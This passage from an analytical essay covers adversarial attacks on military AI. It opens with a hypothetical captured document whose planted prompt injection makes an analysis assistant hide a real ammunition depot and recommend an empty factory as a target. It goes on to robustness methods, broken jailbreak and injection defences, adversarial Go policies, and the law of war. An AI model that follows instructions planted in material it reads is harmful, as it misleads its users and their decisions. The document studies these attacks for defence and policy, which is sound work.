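In a 2024 article for the Lieber Institute, Kwik wrote that belligerents might foreseeably attack chat tools that help commanders make decisions, among other systems. An adversary could tamper with the training data so that the model gives biased advice, or use prompts to draw out a particular answer. He pointed out that neither attack would cause harm directly, because the operator still makes the decision. Smith and Ingram cite a related vulnerability in civilian office software, where Microsoft 365's Copilot could leak data through the documents it consulted.

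Suppose an army's assistant processes 400 captured and intercepted documents and lists likely ammunition depots. Twelve of the documents point to a warehouse beside a railway. To protect the warehouse, the adversary lets the army capture another document that contains an injection. The injection makes the assistant leave the warehouse off its list and put an empty factory at the top, citing three genuine documents that mention it. An analyst reads the list, finds it reasonable and approves the factory as a target.

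The injection changed how the assistant treated the other 400 reports. An ordinary forgery could also have named the factory as a depot, but it would have been one false report among 401, and the assistant would still have listed the warehouse.

The army wanted to read the enemy's documents, so it could not have avoided the problem by rejecting them. The model's tendency to follow its user rather than the document failed first. By David C's argument, nobody should have counted that tendency as a barrier. Smith and Ingram advise limiting automation in such systems. In this case the assistant could write a list but could not order a strike, and that limit held.

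The check that failed was the human approval. The analyst was supposed to catch bad advice but judged only whether it was plausible, using a summary that came from the deceived model. Opening the three cited documents might have exposed the weak case for the factory. It would not have revealed the warehouse, because nothing on the list led to the twelve missing reports. Analysts who review a detector's reports have the same blind spot. (Who is legally responsible for the strike is a separate question.)

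David C recommends that, in software that can take actions, a model's privileges drop to the level of whoever supplied the material it is processing. The equivalent rule for advice would be to trust a summary no more than the least trustworthy document behind it. An analyst who applied this rule would treat the list as something the enemy might have helped to write, and would also look for depots in another way. Even a keyword search for "ammunition" could have found the twelve reports, because it doesn't follow instructions in the text it searches.

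The army could also have the model process each document separately, so that the planted one could corrupt only its own summary. Ordinary software would then count how many summaries mention each site, and the warehouse would be back on the list with twelve mentions. But the model could no longer connect a name in one document with an address in another, and the army may have wanted an assistant to make those connections.

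## Robustness and how far defences reach

Developers can respond to prompt injection and other countermeasures by limiting what a deceived model can do, or by trying to make it harder to deceive. Robustness is how well a model keeps performing when its inputs change, whether by accident or by an opponent's choice. Published defences often work well against the attacks their developers anticipated but poorly against attacks designed to beat them.

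### Three meanings of robustness

Natural robustness is a model's ability to cope with changes that were not made to fool it, such as fog, dusk or a different camera. Testers measure it by counting how many images with such changes the model gets right. The three detectors in the drone test by Zhang and colleagues had some natural robustness. All of them located the unpatched Jeep in most frames, although two were not designed for desert scenes.

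Bounded robustness concerns the worst possible change within a fixed limit. A model f has it for an image x with the correct label y if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where δ is again the change to the pixel values and ε its limit. A single δ that changes the answer is enough to fail the test. A common limit lets each pixel value move by 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this a toy problem and consider it largely unsolved after a decade of work.

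Physical robustness means withstanding anything an opponent can physically do, such as repainting a truck, covering it with branches or parking a dummy beside it. It has no usable formula because nobody can list all the possible actions. Researchers therefore treat bounded robustness as necessary but not sufficient for real security.

A model can perform well in ordinary conditions and still be vulnerable to physical attacks. GPT-4o's output rarely directed the small robotic car to proceed towards a vehicle in its way, but usually did so when that vehicle carried a printed sign. A test of bounded robustness would not have covered this weakness, because the sign changed pixel values in its part of the image by far more than the 8/255 limit.

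### Training against attacks

Adversarial training puts attacked inputs into the training data. The usual formula, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularised in 2017, is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss and E is the average over the training images. The goal is to find the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible after an attacker has changed each image, within the limit, in whatever way makes that image's loss largest.

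Nobody can compute the worst change to an image exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with several gradient steps per image. With ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The resulting model is also usually less accurate on unaltered images. It has learned to resist only the kind of change used in training, so training against faint pixel noise gives little reason to expect resistance to zebra stripes.

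### Certified guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter a model's answer for a particular image. In a method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it cannot shift many votes. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, no change shorter than

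r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the result. σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, then r is 0.58. Turning a single black pixel bright red is a change of length 1, which is already outside the guarantee, and a patch alters thousands of pixels. Stronger noise extends the guarantee but makes the image harder to recognise, and the many runs may take longer than a drone has. Other certificates cover patches up to a chosen size, but an adversary can use a larger patch.

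### Processing the input

A deployer can also alter the input before the model receives it, to try to break the adversary's pattern. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tried an extreme version on their small image classifier, shuffling the pixels in a way that an adversary would find hard to copy. Attacks became much less effective, however much the adversary knew about the model. But shuffling also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 20%, from 73% to 53% if the study means percentage points, or to 58% if it means a relative drop. Such networks recognise objects from patterns of neighbouring pixels, which shuffling destroys.

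The team also tested "shelved models", which protect against theft rather than altering the input. The deployer splits its training data, trains a separate model on each part and fields one of them. If an adversary steals that model's parameters, the deployer swaps in another, so the adversary's attack is designed for the wrong model. With the data split three ways, the models scored 10–12% under a black-box attack, while a single model trained on all the data scored 18%. The single model would have scored 8% if an adversary had stolen its parameters, so shelving gained at most four percentage points after a theft. These figures have the same limits as the team's other tests on tiny pictures.

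Processing that takes less computation sometimes works. In the same study, lowering the sampling rate of recorded speech by too little for people to notice cut a model's accuracy at identifying speakers from 82% to 32%. The team suggests reducing every recording to the lowest rate in use and training the model on those, which loses some detail but removes the difference that caused the errors.

The equivalent defence for language models is to have software paraphrase the input. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), paraphrasing cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 5%. On Mistral-7B, the rate was 50% without paraphrasing and 60% with it, although that result is provisional because simple rules judged the answers. A deployer who had tested only the Llama model would have been misled about how well paraphrasing protects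 Mistral.

### Detection, fusion and human checks

Software can flag inputs that look manipulated instead of cleaning them. When Zhang and colleagues plotted their speech recordings by statistical properties, the crude manipulations formed clearly separate groups, but the computed attack was much harder to tell from untouched speech. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that, more generally, a defender cannot easily distinguish an attack from something real that is new to the model. For example, an adversarial pattern and a new tarpaulin both make a truck look unusual to a model.

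When few images are manipulated, most of a detector's warnings can be false even if it rarely flags a normal image. Suppose an army collects 100,000 images a day, 20 of them manipulated, and its software flags 90% of the manipulated images and 1% of the others. Analysts then receive 18 real warnings and about 1,000 false ones.

Fusion makes deception harder because the adversary must fool several models or sensors at once. Zhang and colleagues recommend processing each image at several sizes, with a separate model for each, because patches tend to work only within a narrow range of scales. They think a patch is extremely unlikely to fool every model, and that disagreement between models could prompt a human review. They did not test this, and an adversary who knew about the arrangement could try to design a patch that works at all the sizes.

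A system can also take a majority vote of its sensors' outputs. If each of three sensors misses a target 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote misses it 2.8% of the time. But the same situation may cause two sensors to fail together. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, so a majority vote would have failed too. The study recommends keeping a continuous record of every object and matching new detections to it regardless of their label. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and the crash investigators said the updated system would have prevented the collision. But extra sensors add weight and cost, which is why many cheap drones carry only a camera.

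Analysts who look only at what the software has reported are unlikely to find vehicles hidden from it. Spot checks of the other images can help. If analysts inspect a random 1% of them and a hidden vehicle appears in 100, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one image of it. With 100,000 images a day, that means inspecting 1,000, and the analysts would still have to recognise the vehicle. An autonomous weapon, by definition, has no human check between choosing a target and firing, so people can discover its errors only in testing or after an attack.

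### Why defences need adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. A test without such attacks may show only that the attacks were weak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for four jailbreaking methods tried on the language model Llama-2. Three succeeded 0%, 3% and 0% of the time, which alone would have made the model look robust, but the fourth succeeded 90% of the time.

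*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest demonstration. A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using gradients, automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences try to make the user's request stand out from untrusted text. Against these, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a standard set of attacks to above 95% with the adapted ones.

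Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, so they gave the attacker ample computing power and mostly ignored cost. They also tested each defence alone, though companies usually combine several. An adversary who sees a drone for ten seconds has far less opportunity to find a working attack, so a defence that fails in such a test might still hold for months in war. The defender could lose this advantage if the adversary captured a working drone and could run its model without limit.

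Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made the problem harder. With an image classifier, researchers know what counts as an attack (a small change that produces a wrong label), can search for one with gradients and can count the successes. With a language model, "harmful" text has no formal definition, and the attacker may write anything. Researchers often use another language model to judge the results, but it can also be wrong or fooled. Companies also update their models without announcement, so one team often can't reproduce another's findings. They grant that newer models are probably harder to attack on average, but see hardly any progress against the worst case.

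Their argument applies only partly to weapons. Armed forces can measure failures more easily, because it is much clearer whether a detector missed a tank than whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. But a physical attacker's options are no more limited than those of someone typing into a chat window. A military assistant that reads captured documents has both problems, since its harmful answers are hard to identify and its attackers' options are just as hard to limit.

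Adaptive testing has since become more common, but researchers haven't settled how to pass it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on software that monitors Google's models, still calls adversarial examples an unsolved problem. All results in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) come from an adversary who knows the defence, except those for one identified defence that was too resource-intensive to test this way. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) had attackers and defenders revise their programs in turn for eight generations, in simulations of a car and a humanoid robot. New attacks beat old defences, the defenders partly recovered, and a few weaknesses persisted throughout. Midway through, attackers began to target the new defence itself. The experiment had only one run for each machine, so it can't show which side usually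 wins.

### Superhuman Go programs that amateurs could beat

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warned that these weaknesses might not disappear as models improve, calling robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". The board game Go provides the clearest test, because its best programs have been far stronger than any human for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters. It won 97% of games against a version of KataGo playing at a superhuman level, though it otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. The opponent led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo did not respond to the threat until too late. One of the researchers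 learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added hand-made examples of the trick to the program's training. The team developed the other two: it trained an attacker and a defender against each other over nine rounds, and it built a new program on a vision transformer, a different type of network. The table shows how often each defended program lost.

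| Defence | Against earlier attacks | Against a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 90% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The programs searched ahead by different amounts in these games, so the table does not rank the defences. The new attack on the first program took 8% as much computing as the defence. The attack on the second took 26% of all the computing that went into the defended program. More search protected the programs in some cases. One attack on the second program won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but 4% when it examined 4,096. Another attack still won 42% at 65,536.

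Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. KataGo's developer confirmed in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that even some attacks that looked different were variations on it. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on one shape did not prepare it for the next. The transformer lost too, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from the training method, in which a program plays only against copies of itself and rarely faces opponents that play strangely on purpose.

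Go should have been an easy case for defence, because the rules allow few moves, the program is far better than its opponents, and learning to resist attacks need not make it worse at ordinary play. A truck detector has none of these advantages. Still, this evidence comes from one game and mostly from programs trained in one way, and the team found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. The team hopes that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against the others. But finding attacks takes far more computing than training against them, 18 times as much in the nine-round experiment.

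Later work has not settled whether Go programs can be defended against such attacks. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining the old design with a transformer greatly reduced the ring attack's success rate, which had averaged 70%. Tseng and colleagues observe that such a hybrid remained vulnerable even when tested on known positions rather than against an attacker trained to beat it. KataGo has since adopted transformers, and *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes the new network as significantly stronger. There seems to be no published test of it against a newly trained attacker.

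In July 2026, the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. According to Guancha (观察者网) in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he received a two-stone handicap, which gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning the deciding game before it began, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He avoided fights and protected his lead. His win is some evidence of how strong the best humans are with a head start, but it is little evidence about robustness, because he played sound Go rather than exploiting a blind spot.

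### Managing the risk without a robust model

Many engineers think a system can be safe enough even if its model is not robust, provided that filters, limits and monitoring around the model make failures rare enough to accept. Rando and colleagues present this view as an alternative to their own. Armed forces already apply the same reasoning to other equipment, buying radars even though every radar can be jammed.

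The best recent results against prompt injection support this view. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences with an automated attacker that rewrote its injections until they got past whatever filter it faced. The strongest defences it met, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the details of an action may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. If a user asks an assistant to send a colleague a summary of a document, for example, such a system can require that the address come from the user, not the document. An injection could still spoil the summary, but it could not send it to somebody else.

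*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves a boundary of this kind and also tests it with attacks. Adaptive attackers, including one with full inside knowledge, failed in all 12 attempts to authorise an action. Twelve failures alone would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 22%, so most of the assurance comes from the proof. *APEX* (2026), which checks each action just before the system carries it out, reports no successful adaptive attacks on two sets of tests while the assistant stayed useful. A rival system stopped more attacks under pressure, largely by also refusing more legitimate work. On a third set, the adaptive attacks were hardly stronger than the standard ones, and the researchers acknowledge that a proper test there would need better attacks.

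These designs work because an office assistant's most dangerous actions, such as sending a file to a stranger, usually fall outside its task, so a rule can forbid them regardless of what the file contains. A rule can't simply forbid an autonomous weapon from firing, because firing is its task. Whether it should fire depends on whether the object in front of it is a tank or a tractor, and it can only tell them apart by using the model that an adversary may have fooled.

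A deployer can still reduce the harm from false positives by restricting a weapon to a certain area, period and number of shots. Spoofing can undermine the limit on area, but a timer and an ammunition count do not depend on satellite signals or on the detector. These limits do not help a weapon find a truck that its detector has missed.

Layering defences can also lead to overconfidence. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 should get through. But an adaptive adversary looks for an attack that passes all three. Rando and colleagues add that complicated and secret defences are hard for outsiders to examine, so weaknesses may stay hidden until somebody exploits them. Armies have better reasons for secrecy than most companies, which makes their claims about safeguards harder to check.

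Zhang and colleagues also recommend having people watch for patterns of failure so that the deployer discovers attacks quickly, since retraining against a known attack is usually easy. An adversary would then have to keep inventing new adversarial patterns, at growing expense. But when an attack hides a vehicle, the people monitoring have little to notice, and they may discover an attack that causes a false positive only because the weapon has already hit the wrong target.

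## Whether countermeasures or weapons gain the upper hand

Retraining against a known attack is usually easy, so a countermeasure that works at first may soon stop working. Countermeasures have a cost advantage if they are cheaper than the deployer's responses, and a speed advantage if the adversary can introduce a new one before the deployer has dealt with the last. Each countermeasure also has to keep working long enough to matter.

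A countermeasure can do badly on cost and speed and still succeed. Maurin judges a deception by whether the enemy spends more on it than the deceiver does, and by whether it gives the deceiver freedom of action. If an army repaints 500 trucks and enemy drones recognise them again after four days, the paint was probably a poor investment, but the deception still succeeded if the army used those four days to move ammunition for an offensive.

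### The adaptation cycle

Zhang and colleagues compare the contest between countermeasures and autonomous weapons with the radar war of 1939–45, in which each side had to notice when one of its systems had been defeated, withdraw it and replace it. In July 1943, British bombers over Hamburg dropped strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. By the following winter, German night fighters were receiving longer-wavelength radar, which the foil did not affect. Britain had held the foil back for more than a year, partly because it feared Germany would copy it.

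For AI, the useful life of a countermeasure is roughly

L = t(notice) + t(fix) + t(field)

where the terms are the times the deployer needs to notice the failure, develop an answer and get it to the weapons. By RAND's estimates, the fix takes days to weeks and delivery takes hours, or weeks if soldiers have to learn new tactics, but the time to notice is highly variable. With a ten-day fix, a countermeasure that the deployer notices after two days lasts about 12 days, and one that goes unnoticed for three months lasts about 100.

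Spot checks can be slow to find a detector's misses. If analysts inspect 1,000 random images a day and one in 50,000 shows a vehicle that the detector missed, they will take 50 days on average to find the first such image. Decoys are easier to learn from, because each one the deployer exposes provides new training images. Maurin calls the time before this happens a "window of first exposure". Retraining helps less against a dummy that looks exactly like the real thing, because a model that learns to reject the dummy will also reject real targets.

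Deciding whether to withdraw a defeated system is harder for drones than it was for radar. A drone that misses some painted trucks still hits others, so the deployer may lose more by grounding it than by letting it miss those trucks. The case for grounding is much stronger when a countermeasure makes drones attack the wrong targets.

### How long a paint scheme lasts

Russia's zebra-striped trucks were easy to notice, and photographs of them were on social media within days, so how long the pattern worked depended mostly on how fast Ukrainian developers could retrain their models. Todd Humphreys expected any one paint job to have "a brief shelf life", according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory. He expected retraining to require thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the pattern and restart the cycle. Developers might not have to wait for that many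 photographs, because they can add stripes to existing pictures digitally.

The opposing view is that endless new patterns could exhaust the people who retrain the models. Newdick writes that it is unclear how hard "infinite" patterns would be to overcome, and cites a warning from Schuyler Moore, then of US Central Command, that people could spend months on a model only for the enemy to change its appearance the next day.

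Moore's estimate of six months and RAND's of days to weeks are compatible, because RAND was estimating the engineering work and Moore was describing how often an organisation updates its models. In the CSIS discussion, she complained that developers update models perhaps twice a year and that users cannot tell them what has changed. At that pace, a pattern introduced on a random date would work for three months on average, even if somebody noticed it immediately. With weekly updates, it would work for three or four days. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who chaired the discussion, cited his colleague Kateryna Bondar's view that models in Ukraine have to change every week because Russian tactics change that often.

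About 100 vendors applied to supply Moore's command with software that would let soldiers retrain models themselves with little or no programming. The command chose five, and groups of users were to try the products the next month without help from the vendors' engineers.

Which side can keep adapting longer depends partly on the number of vehicles, because the work of repainting grows with the size of the fleet and the work of retraining does not. If repainting takes four hours per truck and retraining takes 500 hours (both figures are invented), repainting is more work for any fleet of more than 125 trucks. An army with thousands of trucks would therefore probably fall behind if it kept changing one standard pattern.

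Varying the patterns takes little extra work, since painters who have to paint every truck anyway can make each one different. The outcome depends on whether the model learns to discount paint in general or only the patterns in its training pictures. Go programs that had learned to resist one form of a trap still lost to variations on it, which suggests that new patterns may keep working. But a truck also has a shape, wheels and a hot engine, and a model that relies more on those will be harder to confuse with paint. No published test settles the question for military detectors.

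### The case for a cheap check on autonomous weapons

If paint and dummies could keep exhausting deployers, people with few resources might be able to restrain the use of autonomous weapons without a treaty. That conclusion needs all of the following to be true:

- Models make errors that an opponent can exploit.
- Weak parties, such as militias and small states, can find these errors.
- The errors persist in the field.
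- Deployers respond by holding back.

Very strong evidence shows that models make exploitable errors, but an error protects a vehicle only if it makes the whole attack fail. Adversarial paint does little once a drone has found the vehicle, and if one drone misses it, another may find it from a different angle an hour later.

Weak parties can at least read about attacks, since researchers publish most new attacks on AI openly, unlike new cyberattacks, as Zhang and colleagues observe. In some fields, attacks also require less knowledge of the target model than before. While the RAND team was testing an attack on speech recognition that required full access to the model, other researchers published FAKEBOB, which only had to query a model. It fooled models other than the one it queried in 34–68% of tests, and it worked in 70–100% of tests when played over the air, although researchers usually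 run such tests in a quiet room with the loudspeaker beside the microphone.

It is hard to find an error to exploit in a particular weapon. A militia can't run trials against an enemy drone, and if a painted truck survives a journey, the driver can't tell whether the paint helped. Strong armies use cheap methods too. The best-documented user of tyres, stripes and dummies is Russia, which has one of the world's largest armies. *Swords and Shields*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, notes that forces have typically used autonomous weapons for tactical defence. Decoys that deceive a defensive weapon help the attacker, as Russia's unarmed drones do when they draw Ukrainian interceptors away from armed ones.

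How long errors persist depends on the deployer's supply of data. In Ukraine, more than 100 companies train models on the Brave1 Dataroom, a government collection of battlefield data, according to *Development of interceptor drones*. DefenseMirror's *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data* reports that the collection includes ordinary and thermal images from different sensors, in different weather and at different times of day. These images show aerial targets such as Shaheds, so they don't help a drone that targets trucks. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* credits Russia's most successful use of AI to companies that serve both civilian and military customers and continuously retrain their models on data from both. A deployer at the start of a war has much less data, so its models' errors may persist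 for longer.

The argument is least convincing when it claims that deployers will hold back. There is some evidence of caution in Washington Technology's *AI’s military use is limited by maturity concerns, CENTCOM official says* (2023), which quotes Moore as saying that Central Command was "just dipping a toe in" for many uses of AI because its performance was so uneven. She was talking about immature technology in general rather than countermeasures. Ten months later, she was describing the competition to retrain models faster, so by then unreliability was a reason to invest.

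### Why deployers may press on

Deployers can also answer countermeasures with more data, more sensors and more autonomy. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the New York Times that his ministry would let companies train models on its combat footage because Ukraine "must outperform Russia in every technological cycle" (quoted in DroneXL, 2026).

Russia has kept adding autonomy to its drones too. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a drone that selects its own targets, that October, and in 2026 Russia unveiled the Geran-4, which also finds and strikes targets by itself. Countermeasures did not stop Russia from adding autonomy, but these events don't show that they prompted it to do so, and jamming is a better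 explanation.

In 2025, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 people would be partly or fully removed from decisions to attack, according to Euromaidan Press. He predicted this even though Ukraine's AI drones could not yet reliably hit moving targets, according to the same article.

The gains from AI help to explain this persistence. Bondar found that drones with AI often need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). If s is the success rate of an AI drone and c is the share of its successes that a countermeasure prevents, the deployer still does better with AI as long as

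s(1 − c) > s₀

where s₀ is the success rate without AI. Bondar's figures imply that s is between four and nine times s₀, so a countermeasure would have to prevent between 75% and 89% of the successes before giving up AI saved any drones. No printed pattern has come close to that on a real vehicle outdoors.

This calculation counts only drones. A deployer might give up a weapon after far fewer failures if they killed its own soldiers. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because "often" is not an average and much of the benefit may come from steering rather than recognition. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* attributes a three- to fourfold increase in successful strikes to autonomous navigation, and stripes on a truck do not affect navigation. It adds that AI can recognize some decoys and camouflage that deceive people. A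 deployer who returned to human pilots would therefore escape some countermeasures but become more vulnerable to others.

Countermeasures may still make autonomous weapons more expensive. A thermal camera that defeats the paint adds to the price and weight of every drone, and much of these drones' appeal is that an army can afford to lose them. For a small force facing thousands of drones, a moderate price increase could matter more than any single pattern that fools the software.

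### One model in every weapon

When many weapons run copies of one model, they tend to fail together. If each of ten drones has a 70% chance of hitting a truck and their errors are independent, all ten will miss about six times in a million. If the truck carries a pattern that the shared model cannot recognise, all ten may miss every time. Sending more drones to make up for errors then helps very little.

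A shared model is also quicker to repair, because one software update can reach the whole fleet within hours, whereas a deployer with 20 different models has to test and update each one. Uniform fleets therefore suffer larger failures but may recover sooner if someone detects the failure.

Variety protects a fleet only if the models make different errors. In digital tests, patches computed on one detector often fool others, but the pattern on the wrapped Peugeot did little against newer designs. Mixed fleets may therefore be safer in the field than laboratory results suggest. But models from different companies can make the same errors if they learn from the same pictures. If a shared collection contains no striped trucks, none of the models trained only on it will have learned what one looks like. The collection is also an attractive target for theft or poisoning. DroneXL reports that Ukraine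 lets companies train on its footage without taking possession of the videos. This reduces the risk of theft but does not supply missing images.

Keeping a different model in reserve, like RAND's shelved models, would also help. RAND's models were weaker because they split a small dataset. An army with plenty of data could avoid much of that weakness, but it would have to keep retraining models it wasn't using.

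### The price of human confirmation

If a false positive affects a whole fleet, human confirmation can keep it from becoming a fleet-wide attack, but confirmation takes time. The Hornet's software lets one operator supervise several drones, according to Euromaidan Press. If judging a marked object takes 15 seconds and each drone marks one object a minute, an operator can handle four drones at most. Decoys that double the number of marked objects cut that to two, halving the effective size of the force without causing a wrong strike.

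A truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers 250 metres in those 15 seconds. The delay matters little if the drone's tracker can follow the truck, but a gun that defends a ship against missiles may not have 15 seconds. Confirmation also needs a working radio link. If jamming cuts the link, the deployer must either abandon the attack or let the drone complete it without confirmation, so the check tends to disappear where electronic warfare is heaviest.

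### Caution, accidents and escalation

Unreliable weapons could make governments more cautious, or they could cause accidents that lead to a wider war. The philosopher David Danks, then at Carnegie Mellon University, examined the second possibility in an essay for IEEE Spectrum. He begins with "flash crashes", in which automated trading systems reacted to each other and share prices collapsed within minutes. Markets now have rules to limit such interactions, but opposing armies have no common authority that could impose similar ones.

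Danks expects adversarial attacks to be likely in war. They take effort to prepare, but an enemy has the time and the motive, and AI is most attractive in areas that the enemy controls because those are the most dangerous for soldiers. Both the attack and the machine's response are hard to predict. He still argues that attacks need not be destabilising, because the patterns that fool a model rarely fool a person. People who work alongside the machine, or at least supervise it, can notice and correct its errors.

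Danks worries most about intelligence, where there is too much data for people to check. A government that never lets AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons may still rely on it to monitor the other side's forces. An attack on that software would corrupt the human decision without touching the weapon. Danks doubts that requiring the software's outputs to be explainable would solve the problem. The requirement would exclude some of the best models, and a sensor that does its own processing may discard the original image before anyone can look at it. In a crisis, there may also be no time to check. He answers the objection that intelligence services have always faced deception by arguing that no ordinary trick would make an officer mistake a turtle for a rifle, so experience with human errors is a poor guide to the errors AI can make.

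RAND's later doubts about hiding objects from AI suggest that such attacks may be less likely than Danks feared. But those doubts do not apply to false detections, and a false report that missiles are being readied could obviously worsen a nuclear crisis. Hiding objects can also be dangerous, because a government that wrongly believes it has located all of its rival's launchers may be more tempted to strike first.

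Danks's confidence in human supervision also needs qualifying. People resist adversarial patterns, but they can mistake dummies for real targets, and an analyst who sees only a model's summary can't check it against the object itself. Supervision works best when the person sees the original evidence and has time to consider it.

Competition over models could itself raise tensions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that pressure to adapt may put states "on a collision course" as machine learning enters cyber defence, since even strong defences could have flaws that attackers can exploit. Autonomous weapons could create similar tensions. An army that wants a countermeasure ready on the first day of a war has to study its rival's models in peacetime, perhaps by breaking into the rival's computers, and the rival may see the intrusion as preparation for an attack.

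The short life of countermeasures also creates a risk of surprise attacks. If a pattern works only until the enemy notices it, an army has reason to save its best one for a large operation and then move fast while it still works. But a sensible commander would be reluctant to base an offensive on a countermeasure that nobody has tried on the real weapon.

Experience so far suggests that weapon errors do not escalate automatically. The stray Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states have not led to fighting between NATO and Russia. The governments involved had hours or days to work out what had happened, and the drones belonged to a friendly country. If an autonomous defence had to respond to a false attack within seconds, there would be no time to investigate.

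## The law on deceiving an autonomous weapon

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in war, puts its strictest duties on the party that carries out an attack. When a countermeasure causes an autonomous weapon to hit civilians, the deployer whose weapon fired and the adversary who misled it can each blame the other. If both were right, neither would have owed the civilians those duties.

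### The basic rules

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, although customary law binds them to many of the same rules.

| Rule | Article | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51(2) | Direct operations only at military targets, never at civilians |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage |
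| Precautions in attack | 57 | Take constant care to spare civilians, verify targets, limit harm and call off an attack that proves unlawful |
| Precautions against attacks | 58 | Protect civilians under one's own control as far as feasible |
| Ruses | 37(2) | Camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation are lawful |
| Perfidy | 37(1) | Do not kill, injure or capture an enemy by inviting and betraying trust in legal protection |
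| Emblems | 38 | Do not misuse the red cross, the flag of truce or similar signs |
| Human shielding | 51(7) | Do not use the presence of civilians to protect military targets |

Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence "against the adversary", regardless of which side is on the defensive. Only an attacker must weigh proportionality and take the detailed precautions in Article 57(2). A party that is not attacking must still respect distinction, take constant care and protect the civilians under its control. Kwik concludes that even a party that is not legally an attacker may not use a countermeasure that will obviously cause a weapon to strike indiscriminately in a crowded street.

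Most countermeasures are ordinary ruses. If a deception makes a bomb miss its target and hit a house, the law traditionally treats the strike as an attack by the party that dropped the bomb. Zebra stripes, dummy launchers and patches that hide vehicles therefore raise few new legal problems. The law is harder to apply to countermeasures that make a weapon shoot at something else or that exploit the weapon's compliance with the law.

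### Turtles from the market

In his article for the Lieber Institute, Kwik imagines a town occupied by an army called Alpha. Alpha guards the town with AI sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One day, the guns kill dozens of civilians on their way home from the market. Each victim was carrying a turtle figurine that a vendor had been giving away. Public outrage forces Alpha to withdraw its guns. Weeks later, investigators conclude that Alpha's enemy, Beta, made the turtles and smuggled them into town. A pattern on the shells makes the guns' software classify the turtles as rifles, as in the MIT experiment.

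Beta would clearly be the attacker if it had hacked a gun and aimed it at the villagers, but it never controlled the guns. Kwik argues that handing out the turtles was itself an attack, which Beta carried out through Alpha's weapons. Many lawyers already accept that a harmless-looking cyber operation can be an attack if its effects are violent. Beta wanted civilians to die, so it violated Article 51(2), and the people responsible may be guilty of a war crime.

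The legal question in the story is easy because Beta's motive is obvious and its turtles work reliably. A real adversary would more often want something less extreme, such as a wasted shot, and would know much less about what its pattern would do.

### Kwik's five strategies

Kwik therefore sorts countermeasures against AI by what the adversary wants and what harm it can foresee.

| Strategy | What the adversary wants | Is the adversary attacking? |
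|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The weapon fires on the deployer's own forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The weapon fires on civilians | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | The weapon wastes its fire, no matter on what | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
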